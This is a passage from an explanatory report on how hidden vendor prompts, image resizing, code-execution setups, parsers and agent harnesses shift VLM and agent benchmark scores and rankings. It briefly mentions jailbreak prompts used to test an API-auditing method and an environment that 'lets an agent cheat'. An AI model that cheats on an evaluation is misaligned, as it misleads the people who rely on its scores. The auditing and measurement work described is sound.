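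For each model, Anthropic lists the same length for the hidden text whether a request allows the model to use its tools or forbids it. Evaluators can use these two settings to test a model with and without tools while keeping the hidden text nearly constant.

OpenAI's web search tool adds far more. In the Bogotá developer's test, attaching it raised the input from 61 tokens to 4,497. Some of the extra 4,436 tokens must describe the tool, and the developer could not read the rest. Evaluators who enable web search therefore also give the model several pages of OpenAI's instructions.

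### How much can a system prompt change a score?

Only the vendor can remove a hidden instruction and run the test again. Anthropic did this for Claude Code in April 2026, after weeks of complaints about quality, and published the result in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. On 16 April, it had added a line to the system prompt to make Claude Opus 4.7 less wordy, limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no harm in several weeks of internal testing.

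Anthropic then removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April. The company doesn't name the evaluation or say whether the 3% is in percentage points. The effect also varied between evaluations, since the earlier ones had not detected it.

If the drop was in percentage points, one line of a prompt changed the score about as much as the full set of chart tools changed Haiku's score in the chart study. An effect of that size would be far too small to explain the 17-point gap between Haiku and the small Qwen, but it could easily reorder two models separated by a point or two.

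The complaints also had two causes outside the system prompt. In March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, and a bug later made Claude lose its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. All three changes affected Claude Code and the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, but not the API. An evaluator who tested Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in early April could have gotten a different score from one who used the API on the same day.

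Longer instructions can also do harm. Mason cites a 2026 experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues on the instruction files that coding agents read before starting work on a project. Agents performed worse and cost more to run when a language model had written these files. The researchers concluded that unnecessary requirements make tasks harder.

Instructions may also contradict each other. Mason found that Claude Code's prompt included an instruction to always use the to-do-list tool TodoWrite, and an instruction to never use it in the sections on saving code. He did not measure whether this lowered scores. OpenAI warns that contradictory prompts can hurt GPT-5 more than other models, because it uses reasoning tokens trying to reconcile them. The same may happen when a hidden instruction contradicts one that the evaluator wrote. Giving every model the same prompt would then lower some models'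 scores more than others', and the evaluator would see only the lower scores.

These measurements show that a short instruction can change an agent's results. None of them involved reading images, so they don't show how much OpenAI's or Anthropic's hidden text affects a VLM's results on charts or photographs.

### How can an outsider find hidden text?

The simplest way to detect injected information is to ask a question that the model can answer only with it. Willison's question about the date worked because the correct answer changes every day. Repeating it on another day would rule out a lucky guess, and asking close to midnight UTC would show whose clock the date comes from. Evaluators can also ask the model to repeat any text it has received. The user in the 2024 thread recovered the sentence about GPT-4o mini's training data this way.

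Questions like these reveal facts more reliably than they reveal rules. An instruction to be brief contains no fact to test, so the evaluator has to rely on the model's description of it. The evaluator must also guess what to ask about, and will miss a rule about refusing pictures, for example, by asking only about the date.

Another method is to compare the number of tokens the vendor reports with the number the evaluator sent. The easiest way is to send the same request with and without one feature, since the difference shows how much text came with the feature. The Bogotá developer discovered the size of OpenAI's web search addition this way. The count does not show what the text contains, and it would stay the same if the vendor swapped one instruction for another of equal length.

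Some additions don't appear in the token count. In the GPT-4o mini case, the user sent 11 tokens and OpenAI reported 11, even though it had added a sentence. Anthropic's *Token counting* says that its counting service may include tokens that Anthropic adds for "system optimizations", and that customers do not pay for them. Anthropic does charge for the tool-use prompt, so an evaluator could detect that prompt from a bill, but not these other additions.

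Statistical tests look for the effects of hidden text on the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from a service and from a trusted copy of the model, then test whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. Their test uses a score *k* for how similar two answers are. *DiFR* (2025), a later paper on verifying model services, describes one version that compares answers character by character or token by token. If *x* and *x′* are answers from the trusted copy, and *y* and *y′* are answers from the service, the test estimates

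E[*k*(*x*, *x′*)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y′*)] − 2 · E[*k*(*x*, *y*)],

where E means the average over many answers. The result is zero if the two distributions are the same. It rises when answers from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other source, as they would if a hidden prompt made the service's answers shorter.

With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically caught a real difference about three times in four. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 responded differently from the weights Meta had released. The test cannot identify the cause. It could be a hidden prompt, but so could quantization, in which a host stores the weights less precisely to save money. *API-TAIL*, a paper from October 2026, notes that even the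 choice of serving software can change a model's answers when the weights and settings stay the same.

Newer tests need fewer answers from the service. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, take one answer per prompt and rank it among typically 100 answers from a local copy of the model. If the service runs the same model in the same way, its answer is equally likely to land at any rank. They tested the method on several kinds of tampering, including jailbreak prompts (instructions meant to get around a model's safety training). The method in *API-TAIL* (2026) also takes one answer per prompt, but counts how many answers the claimed model would be very unlikely to produce. It first estimates the service's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, and allows for legitimate differences in serving software.

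Both methods require a copy of the model that the evaluator can run, which rules out Claude, GPT and Gemini. For these, the only reference is the vendor's own service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used vendors' services to check "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models. One reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini gave detectably different answers from OpenAI's on two sets of science and mathematics questions. According to the paper, the cases where the test found no difference do not prove that the reseller is serving the real model faithfully, because the test covers only the prompts it sampled.

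This approach can expose a reseller's hidden prompt but not the vendor's. If OpenAI adds the same instructions to every request, they affect both sets of answers, so comparing the two won't reveal them. An evaluator could still compare the official service's answers from this month and last month, which might show that something had changed. Token probabilities would make small changes easier to spot, but OpenAI does not return them for GPT-6 models while they are reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra cannot run without reasoning. Even if the difference were clear, the evaluator could not tell whether OpenAI had changed the prompt, the model or the software that serves it.

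## How do image handling and the place where code runs differ between vendors?

Evaluators can sometimes calculate exactly how a vendor's service changes an image, even though they cannot read its hidden prompt. Anthropic's developer guide *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the rule for shrinking images, along with code that reproduces it. The rule matters most when an answer depends on something only a few pixels wide, which is common for agents that have to click on things.

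### A small icon on a 4K screen

Suppose a 4K screenshot (3840 × 2160 pixels) contains an icon 32 pixels wide, centred 3120 pixels from the left edge and 1200 from the top. An evaluator sends the screenshot to models from three vendors and asks each one where to click.

Claude reads an image in patches of 28 × 28 pixels. Claude 4.7 and later models accept up to 4,784 patches and 2,576 pixels on the longer side, while older models accept up to 1,568 of each. Anthropic's service shrinks a larger image to the biggest size that meets both limits and keeps its proportions. Claude Opus 5.5 therefore receives the screenshot at 2576 × 1449, with the icon about 21 pixels wide. Claude Haiku 4.5 receives it at 1456 × 819, with the icon about 12 pixels wide and covering less than a fifth of one patch.

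OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra receives the screenshot at full size by default, so the icon keeps its 32 pixels. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested slightly older models from all three vendors on screenshots like this one. They sent 4K images at their original size to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google accepts files of up to 20 megabytes inside a request, but that limit doesn't determine how many pixels the model processes.

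| Model | Screenshot after the service's published resizing | Width of the icon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, default detail | 3840 × 2160 | 32 pixels |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2576 × 1449 | About 21 pixels |
| Older Claude models | 1456 × 819 | About 12 pixels |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Accepted at 3840 × 2160; size inside the model uncertain | 32 pixels on arrival |

Image size can also confound a comparison between two models from one vendor. With Opus 4.7, Anthropic more than tripled the number of pixels Claude could receive, so comparing Opus 4.7 with an older Claude on 4K screenshots changes both the model and the image it receives. Sending both models a 1456 × 819 copy of each screenshot would solve this, because the service wouldn't need to shrink it for either. The same method works across vendors when the question is which model sees better.

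### Turning the answer back into a click

Claude gives coordinates in pixels of the image it received. If Opus 5.5 finds the icon perfectly, it answers (2093, 805). For an original of width *W* and height *H* that the service shrank to *w* × *h*, the harness has to convert the answer (*x*, *y*) to

(*x* · *W*/*w*, *y* · *H*/*h*),

which here gives (2093 × 3840/2576, 805 × 2160/1449) = (3120, 1200). A harness that skips this step clicks about 1,100 pixels away from the icon, and the grader records a miss for a model that made no mistake. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* warns developers about this mismatch.

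Smaller errors are harder to notice. An evaluator might read that older Claude models have a limit of 1,568 pixels on the longer side and assume that the screenshot arrives at 1568 × 882. That size would need 56 × 32 = 1,792 patches, which exceeds the patch limit, so the service shrinks the image further. If an older Claude model finds the icon in this smaller image, it answers (1183, 455). The harness scales that answer as if the image were 1568 × 882 and clicks at roughly (2897, 1114), about 240 pixels from the icon.

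The patch limit can also shrink an image whose sides are both within the length limit, such as a scanned A4 page of 1075 × 1520 pixels. According to Anthropic, overlooking this is the most common cause of misaligned coordinates. The service also adds a blank strip at the bottom and right to complete the last row and column of patches. A harness that counted this strip when converting coordinates would click about 6 pixels too high on the 4K screenshot. It would still hit the 32-pixel icon but miss one 10 pixels high.

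Anthropic's service can silently resize oversized images, but evaluators can ask it to reject them instead. It automatically rejects oversized screenshots that a harness returns through Anthropic's own computer-use tools. The same 4K screenshot can therefore be slightly blurred when attached to a message but cause an error when returned by one of these tools.

### Pixels or fractions?

Kumar and colleagues avoided the conversion by asking every model for fractions of the image's width and height. The icon's position is then (0.8125, 0.556) at any image size. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 still answered in pixels about 10% of the time. They reduced this to about 1% with a long system prompt and also used a parser that rejected any coordinate above 1.0001.

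Anthropic advises developers to ask Claude for pixels, so the common format was probably a poor fit for Claude. The longer prompt meant to fix this doesn't make the comparison fully fair. If only Claude received it, the models had different instructions. If all three received it, GPT and Gemini were following instructions written to fix a problem with Claude.

Gemini wrote some numbers in scientific notation, such as 5.92e-01, in about 2% of calls, and the researchers extended the parser to accept them. In about 10% of the calls that contained a click, Gemini mixed two scales, giving the horizontal position as a fraction and the vertical one as a number from 0 to 1,000. For example, it might give the icon's position as (0.8125, 556). The strict parser rejected these mixed positions, even though a person could guess what they meant.

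The choice of parser could affect the ranking. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of detailed screenshots from professional software, a model scores a point when its click lands inside the right element. GPT-5.4 scored 36.7%, Sonnet 4.6 34.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 31.3%. If the parser had discarded 10% of Gemini's clicks, and those clicks were right as often as the others, accepting them would add about 3.5 points to Gemini's score and put it just ahead of Sonnet.

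Format errors at these rates cannot explain every gap. On ScreenSpot-V2, an easier benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 87.0% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model, scored 88.3%, while Sonnet and Gemini scored about 45%. As with Haiku's low score in the chart study, either the models differ this much or something else in the setup went wrong, and the scores don't show which. Kumar and colleagues were comparing ways to estimate a model's uncertainty, not ranking models by accuracy.

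The way they resized Claude's screenshots also had a small flaw. They shrank them to 1,568 pixels on the longer side to match the service, but by Anthropic's rule, the service would have shrunk a 4K screenshot again, to 1,456 pixels. The coordinates stayed correct because they were expressed as fractions, but the second resizing may have blurred small details.

### One look or several

All these models had to answer from a single view of the screen, without tools. GPT-5.4 scored 36.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro under these conditions, but 85.4% in a public result where it could use Python to crop and enlarge the screenshot repeatedly. This 48.7-point difference is nine times the gap between the best and worst of the three vendors' models in single calls.

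Tool access also reverses a ranking. POINTS-GUI-G-8B, an open-weight model specialised in screenshots, scored 58.3% from a single view. It would beat GPT-5.4 on a leaderboard that forbids tools but lose badly to GPT-5.4's public result of 85.4% with them. That result comes from a different setup, so other differences, such as the reasoning budget, may have contributed to GPT-5.4's gain. But cropping is a plausible main cause, since it enlarges small icons in the model's view and gives the model another chance to find them.

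Cropping also partly compensates for a vendor's resizing. If the harness keeps the original 4K file, it can cut out a 1000 × 800 pixel region and send it to an older Claude without shrinking, so the icon arrives at its full 32 pixels. A zoom tool should therefore help more when a vendor's service shrinks large images than when it doesn't, even if the models' vision is equally good. As far as the published comparisons show, nobody has measured this effect separately.

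### Red circles and compressed pictures

Even image details that people would ignore can change how models rank. In *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025) tested nine VLMs on questions about points marked on a picture. Some of the questions came from BLINK, a benchmark of quick visual judgements. In BLINK's relative-depth task, a model must say which of two marked points is closer to the camera. The usual marker is a small red circle with a label above it. The researchers tried 16 variants, changing the marker's colour, shape, size or label while keeping the questions the same.

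On BLINK's depth task with the usual markers, the open-weight model InternVL3-8B came joint fourth with 76.5%, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro's 77.7%. With square markers, InternVL3 fell to eighth with 63.5%, while Gemini rose to 84.7%. With larger labels, InternVL3 came joint third and Gemini fifth.

All the published scores are multiples of 1/85, so the test probably had 85 questions. If so, InternVL3 got one more question right with larger labels and Gemini got one fewer, a reversal that chance could easily explain. The result for square markers is stronger, since InternVL3 got eleven fewer questions right with them.

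Feng and colleagues addressed the small sample by building a much larger benchmark, VPBench, and comparing markers on the same questions. For each model, at least one marker changed accuracy by more than chance would explain. Rankings on the depth questions still changed with marker color. Llama 4 Scout was ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash with red markers, but Gemini 2.5 Flash came first overall with blue ones. No marker was best for every model, so benchmark designers have no neutral choice.

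Marker size and label position generally mattered more than colour or shape. When a vendor's service shrinks a picture, it also shrinks the markers, so a benchmark that gives every model the same red circle may still show some models a smaller circle than others. Feng and colleagues did not test vendors' resizing.

They also saved the pictures with different amounts of JPEG compression, which reduces file size by discarding fine detail. People can barely see the difference at these quality levels, but the models' ranks on BLINK's depth task still changed considerably, even Gemini 2.5 Pro's. On MME, a more conventional benchmark that relies more on knowledge, only two models swapped places. BLINK's small size probably exaggerates this contrast, since one or two answers can change a model's rank there.

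An evaluator may compress pictures for one vendor without realizing that this changes the experiment. Kumar and colleagues worked under a 5-megabyte limit for Claude and a 20-megabyte limit for Gemini, and the obvious way to fit a large screenshot under the smaller limit is to save it as a JPEG. Anthropic warns that heavy compression can make text hard to read, especially after several rounds. Evaluators can avoid this difference by preparing one file that every service accepts and sending it to all of them. Feng and colleagues go further and suggest comparing models with opaque internals separately from the rest.

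### Where the code runs

When a model crops a screenshot with a few lines of Python, a vendor-hosted interpreter runs them on the vendor's machines. The vendor chooses the libraries, memory and time limit, and decides whether the code can reach the internet and whether files and variables persist between calls. If the imaging library is missing, the model has to find another way to crop. If variables don't persist, it must reload the screenshot on each call.

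Vendors have not always published these limits. In July 2025, *Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, 2025) found a documented time limit of 30 seconds for Google's interpreter but none for OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Mistral's. Chua then ran deliberately heavy programs on Google's and OpenAI's interpreters. Between 28% and 65% of the runs timed out for Google's models, compared with 12% to 21% for OpenAI's. Chua attributes the difference partly to Google's limit. A program that takes 40 seconds would fail on Google's interpreter however good the model that wrote it.

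Evaluators can avoid such differences by running the code in their own container, using the same libraries and limits for every model and recording them. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an Apple benchmark of agents that work with images, ran all code in a single interpreter of its own. The interpreter kept its variables throughout a task, rejected unsafe imports and capped memory, running time and the amount of output.

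If an agent "runs in Docker" but its model is closed, as with Haiku in the chart study, only its tools are in the container. When a tool there crops a screenshot, the harness still has to send the crop to the vendor, whose service may shrink it again.

The machine a model runs on can affect its output even when an evaluator controls the whole system. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, ran 15 open-weight models on their own or rented machines and accidentally ran eleven episodes twice. The three pairs from the same rented instance matched token for token. The other eight pairs ran under two versions of the graphics driver, and all eight differed. In five of these, the score changed, or the agent received a planned correction in only one of the runs. A closed model's answers could shift in the same way whenever its vendor updates a driver.

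Resource limits also affect which models succeed. *AGIBenchmark* raised its output limit before the real test because the original limit was cutting off successful work by models that reason at length. It based its time limits on the slowest model. Of the final 1,080 episodes, 23 ended at the output limit and none at a time limit. Stricter limits would have favoured models that are fast or brief.

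Epoch AI considers the execution environment a moderate influence compared with the harness, with little effect unless it is broken or lets an agent cheat. For example, infrastructure problems led OpenAI to test o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. The resulting scores are not quite comparable with scores on all 500, particularly if the missing problems are harder than average.

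### Two meanings of "code execution"

The phrase "with code execution" can describe two very different abilities. *I-PTC* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared them on 240 tasks without images, in which agents used simulated services such as calendars, grocery shops and payment apps. In one task, the agent has gift-card balances at several shops and must buy a list of groceries with as little cash as possible. Half of the main tasks need more than 50 calls to the simulated services.

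The researchers tested four arrangements:

- *Traditional tool calling*: the model makes one call, reads the result and decides on the next.
- *Hosted interpreter*: the model can also run code on the vendor's servers, but that code cannot call the shops. The model still makes every call itself and copies the results into its program.
- *Provider-native execution*: the model's code can call the shops directly, so a short loop can check every price.
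- *I-PTC*: the researchers' own runtime, where code can also call the shops and variables persist from one piece of code to the next.

| Model | Traditional tool calling | Hosted interpreter | Provider-native execution | I-PTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.6% | 17.6% | 76.2% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.1% | 9.6% | 74.2% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 51.7% | 75.4% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 10.8% | 39.4% | 60.8% | 72.8% |
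| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.8% | Not available | 82.6% | 82.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.0% | Not available | 80.0% | 80.6% |

An evaluator could accurately report GPT-5.4's score as 17.6% or 76.2% with OpenAI's code execution. The ranking also depends on the setup, as Gemini 3.1 Pro leads GPT-5.4 by 49 points with traditional tool calling but trails it by 0.8 points with provider-native execution. An interpreter can also lower a model's score, as Google's did for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

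The tools in the provider-native column differ in kind, though. Claude used a tool that Anthropic offers to customers. GPT used an experimental mode of Codex that accepts only JavaScript and starts afresh each time. Google had no equivalent in July 2026, so Mao and colleagues built a small Python interpreter on top of Gemini CLI. Gemini's lower scores in that column may therefore reflect this interpreter. The GPT and Gemini results there also come from single runs, which are too few to tell which model is ahead when the gap is 0.8 points.

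OpenAI's models could reason while they had tools in Codex, but not in the older OpenAI interface that the researchers used for most GPT runs. This is possibly why GPT-5.4 mini did better in Codex than in I-PTC, though the two were practically equal, at 74.2% and 73.6%, when the researchers switched off a learning feature of I-PTC and compared single runs. Lack of reasoning can't fully explain why GPT-5.4 scored 18.6% with traditional tool calling, because it scored 80.0% in I-PTC through the same interface.

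Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 211 seconds per task through Gemini CLI and 54 seconds in I-PTC. The Gemini CLI runs were slower mainly because every call to a simulated service had to pass through the command-line program. Under a three-minute limit per task, many of the slower runs would have counted as failures.

Letting variables persist helped less than letting code call tools. Mao and colleagues tested persistence with GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, each in four versions of the system. Persistence raised all eight scores by 0.6 to 5.7 points, though several gains were small enough to be due to chance. If an evaluator let variables persist for one vendor's model but not another's, the resulting score difference could be as large as many gaps between models ranked next to each other.

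### One interpreter, two ways to reach it

Ma and colleagues' benchmark runs every model's code in the same interpreter, which removes the difference in machines between vendors. Its 258 scenarios require agents to act on information in pictures, for example by reading product photos and filling a shopping cart. Models can reach the interpreter in two ways. In Code-Execution mode, the model writes Python in an ordinary reply, and the harness extracts and runs it. In Tool-Use mode, the model makes structured calls through the vendor's own tool interface, and one of the tools runs code.

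Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 7.7 points higher in Code-Execution mode than in Tool-Use mode, Qwen3.5-397B 6.6 points higher and GPT-5.4 1.2 points higher. Kimi K2.6 scored higher in Tool-Use mode. The standard deviation across repeated runs was below 1.3 points, so GPT-5.4's difference could be noise, but Claude's is much too large for that. Switching from Code-Execution to Tool-Use mode puts Claude 6.5 points further behind GPT-5.4, even though the tasks and interpreter are the same.

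Ma and colleagues conclude that the better mode depends on the model, and the vendor's service may be part of the reason. Anthropic adds an extra system prompt when a request includes tools, and Code-Execution requests include none. Claude's 7.7-point gain in that mode may come both from writing code freely and from avoiding the hidden prompt. An evaluator could test this by attaching an unneeded tool to the Code-Execution requests and checking whether Claude's score drops.

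The benchmark also shows how the effects of a vendor's image resizing can be mistaken for a model's poor vision. About half the failures of the strongest models came from misreading an image in an otherwise correct workflow, which the researchers attribute to the models' limited visual precision. Claude 4.5 Opus, which receives images at the smaller of Anthropic's two sizes, succeeded in 37.2% of scenarios with screenshots and 55.4% of those with documents, charts and tables. The screenshots came from ScreenSpot-Pro, whose 4K images the service would have shrunk to 1456 × 819, so some of the errors may come from details that never reached the model. However, Opus succeeded in only 33.8% of scenarios with natural images containing little text, so the shrinking of screenshots can't explain all its errors.

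### Service errors in the model's score

A model can also lose points when an error prevents it from answering. Epoch AI found many examples when it compared companies that host open-weight models. Its main test was GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of 198 difficult science questions. Epoch AI retried each question up to three times after an error, then counted any remaining error as a wrong answer. It normally fixes such errors before publishing a score, but here it wanted to show what happens when they aren't fixed.

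Several hosts refused requests because of rate limits, which substantially lowered their scores for GLM-4.6. Others returned empty or truncated answers. Some cut replies off below their advertised maximum length, and a few replies took longer than ten minutes. Epoch AI sent a reasoning effort setting through OpenRouter, but it never reached Amazon Bedrock, so OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. This error is especially hard to detect because every request succeeds.

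Hosts had more trouble with GLM-4.6, which was new, than with established models such as Qwen3. Evaluators usually rush to test new models, so an early ranking can underrate a model whose hosts haven't yet fixed their bugs. This mainly affects open-weight models, which many companies serve. Closed models have fewer hosts to choose from, and evaluators have fewer ways to check whether the host caused a low score.

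The format of a request can change a model's score even when no request fails. Many vendors accept requests in OpenAI's Chat Completions format as well as their own, so an evaluator can write one program for all of them. The Chinese company MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points between its own format and Chat Completions on tau-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses format. Both vendors want customers to adopt the formats they tested, so their figures may be too high. But if MiniMax's figure is even roughly right, using one common format for every vendor could lower a model's score by more than most of the gaps between leading models.

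Anthropic applies a stricter size limit when a request contains more than 20 images, and recommends keeping each side to 3,000 pixels or less. Images from earlier turns count toward the 20 if the harness sends them again. An agent that adds a 4K screenshot at every step could therefore work normally for 20 steps and then get an error on the next. Because it would fail only on long tasks, the model would look bad at planning.

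Claude refuses to name people in pictures, so a benchmark that asks who appears in a photograph would count its refusals as errors. If another vendor allows its model to answer, the comparison measures the two companies' policies.

*AGIBenchmark* contains the clearest case of a parser determining a model's score. Nemotron-3-Nano 4B, a small open-weight model, completed none of the 24 basic tasks. In 64 of its 72 episodes, the last reply was text without a recognised tool call. In 60 of those 64, the text was a tool call written with XML-like tags that Ollama, the program serving the model, didn't recognise. The model usually used a format that Ollama could parse, but the benchmark ended an episode after a single text reply.

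The researchers kept the zero but attribute it mainly to the mismatch between the model and Ollama. Nobody knows how many tasks the model would have completed with a better parser. Another model, North-Mini-Code-1.0, also completed none of the basic tasks and ended 53 episodes with text, but none of those replies was a tool call. The two models have the same score and mostly the same recorded reason for stopping, so only their final replies show that the first model was still trying to use a tool.

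## How much can the harness change scores and rankings?

Nemotron-3-Nano 4B scored zero largely because of a parser, but one extreme case doesn't show how much harnesses usually affect scores. Measuring that requires running several models in several harnesses on the same tasks. Some of the studies that did this in 2026 found that changing the harness moved scores far more than changing the model, while others found that it moved them far less. Much of the disagreement comes from which models and harnesses the researchers chose.

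### Video editing in 20 combinations

*AgenticVBench* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 video-editing tasks of four kinds. The agent had to pick clips that match a storyboard (Assembly), find and fix a defect (Repair), put shuffled shots back in order (Sequencing), or turn a long video into a short one, such as a trailer (Repurpose). Each of seven VLMs ran in two open-source harnesses, OpenCode and OpenClaw, and six also ran in their vendor's own harness (Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI). Each of the 20 combinations of model and harness attempted every task three times.

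The harness made the biggest difference to GPT-5.5 on Assembly, where it scored 38% in Codex, 37% in OpenCode and 18% in OpenClaw. OpenClaw passes images to a second model and gives the main model only the second model's descriptions, so GPT-5.5 chose clips without seeing them. The wrong clips in Assembly differ from the right one in only one way, such as the camera angle, which a description can easily omit. The 18% therefore partly measures how well the second model interprets images. On Sequencing, however, GPT-5.5 did best in OpenClaw. Cao and colleagues think working from descriptions helped it follow a story across many clips.

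Assembly scores correct for guessing. Each slot in the storyboard has three candidate clips, so an agent that gets a fraction *r* of the slots right scores

(*r* − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3).

If no run failed outright, a score of 38% therefore means that about 59% of slots were right, and a score of 18% means that about 45% were. The benchmark has 72 slots, so the harness changed about ten choices per run.

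The same correction exaggerates another result. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 0.009 on Assembly in OpenCode and 0.073 in OpenClaw, which Cao and colleagues describe as an eightfold gap due to the harness. But these scores correspond to getting 34% and 38% of slots right, and guessing gets 33%. Random guessing in both harnesses would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time.

Codex was the best harness for GPT-5.5 on three of the four kinds of task, which suggests that a native harness helps. However, its lead over OpenCode on Assembly was only one point. Cao and colleagues call it rare for Gemini 3.1 Pro to do much better outside Gemini CLI. They describe one such run in OpenCode, where the model put nine shuffled clips in the correct order. Each harness kept its own tools, prompts and default settings, so any of these might explain a native harness's advantage.

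The best single run on Repurpose came from Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI. It made a narrated 60-second recap of a short film without looking at any frames. Gemini extracted some frames but never opened the files, and Gemini CLI shows a model an image only when the model opens the file. Gemini wrote the narration from the brief. A harness that displayed the frames automatically would have tested Gemini's vision on the same task.

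### Six models in one harness, one model in five

In *GameReplica*, Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave agents an unfamiliar web game that they could explore only by clicking, typing and looking at screenshots. The agents had to write a working copy of the game and list its rules. The benchmark has 25 games at five levels of difficulty, and every configuration attempted each version three times. The score averages how well the agent listed the rules, programmed them and reproduced the game's appearance.

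Qiao and colleagues first ran six models in Claude Code, then ran Claude Opus 4.8 in five harnesses. The system prompt, containers and two-hour limit stayed the same throughout.

| Model, in Claude Code | Score | Harness, with Claude Opus 4.8 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.6 | Claude Code | 71.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.0 | Codex | 68.3 |
| Grok v4.5 | 27.9 | Hermes | 67.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 17.8 | OpenClaw | 60.2 |
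| Kimi K3 | 12.8 | OpenHands | 58.2 |
| Deepseek-Flash | 4.0 | | |

Scores span 67.6 points across models but only 13.4 points across Opus 4.8's harnesses. Opus 4.8 scored 15 points higher in its worst harness than GPT-5.5 did in Claude Code. Nobody ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, its native harness, so its score of 43.0 may be too low. But Codex would have to add almost 29 points to match Opus 4.8's best score, more than twice the 13.4-point range.

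The harness mattered more on harder games. Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw scored between 70.2 and 72.1 at the easiest level, but scores at the hardest level ranged from 53.5 for OpenClaw to 68.6 for Claude Code. Longer tasks give a harness more chances to lose information or mishandle an error, so a comparison on short tasks can underestimate its effect.

The design can't show whether the five harnesses would affect other models as they affected Opus 4.8. Testing this requires running every model in every harness.

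### Do models do best in their own vendor's harness?

Opus 4.8 scored only 3.3 points higher in Claude Code than in Codex, but other differences between harnesses are larger. Zhang and colleagues cite a leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro, a difficult coding benchmark, on which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of problems in a shared harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The six leading models differed by only 4.9 points in the shared harness. If a leaderboard tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and its rivals in the shared harness, Opus 4.5 would therefore have a large lead, mostly because of the harness.

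*MedicalHarness* contains a clear exception. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored higher in Claude Code than in Codex on all four kinds of medical task in the study. The gap was largest on tasks that required using hospital and insurance websites, where it succeeded 26% of the time in Claude Code and never in Codex. It used 4.09 million tokens per task in Claude Code but only 0.10 million in Codex, so it seems to have stopped early in Codex. A native harness is therefore a reasonable first choice for a vendor's main models, but an evaluator can't assume that every model from that vendor will score highest in it.

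### A ratio of 7.8

In a small experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran three models (OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1) in three harnesses on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The problems involve code but no images.

The Minimal harness let the model's history grow without compressing it and did not retry failed tool calls. The Improved harness summarized old steps, offered fewer tools with shorter descriptions, explained errors clearly and retried failed calls. The Full harness also checked each step, watched for loops and could return to an earlier state. Each combination ran twice, and the table gives the average percentage of problems solved.

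| Harness | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.1 | Model variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 55.0 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 58.5 | 59.0 | 56.5 | 1.17 |
| Full | 63.5 | 60.5 | 65.5 | 4.22 |
| **Harness variance** | 12.17 | 13.72 | 29.56 | |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. GLM-5.1's three scores lie 5.7 below, 1.7 below and 7.3 above their mean of 58.2, so their variance is 29.56. The average of the three harness variances is (29.56 + 12.17 + 13.72)/3 = 18.48. The average of the three model variances, calculated along the rows, is (1.72 + 1.17 + 4.22)/3 = 2.37. The average harness variance is therefore 7.8 times the average model variance.

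Variances are in squared points, so their ratio makes the difference look larger than it is in the scores. The standard deviation was 4.3 points across harnesses, about three times the 1.5 points across models.

Zhang and colleagues chose the three models because their coding scores were close (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6 on the leaderboard they used), so the model variance was likely to be small. If the experiment had included a fourth model that scored 20 points below the average of the others in every harness, the ratio would have fallen from 7.8 to about 0.2. The ratio also depends on the choice of harnesses. Without the Minimal harness, which lacks features that most real harnesses have, it would be about 3.3.

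The researchers don't claim that the 7.8 figure applies elsewhere, and they limit their argument to long tasks and models of similar ability. This case still matters because readers use leaderboards mainly to choose between similar models. But the researchers admit that they judged similarity using a leaderboard, whose scores may also depend on harnesses.

### Six reversals out of nine

Zhang and colleagues also count ranking reversals. For example, GPT-5.4 beats GLM-5.1 in the Minimal harness but loses to it in the Full one. With three pairs of models and three pairs of harnesses, nine reversals were possible, and six occurred.

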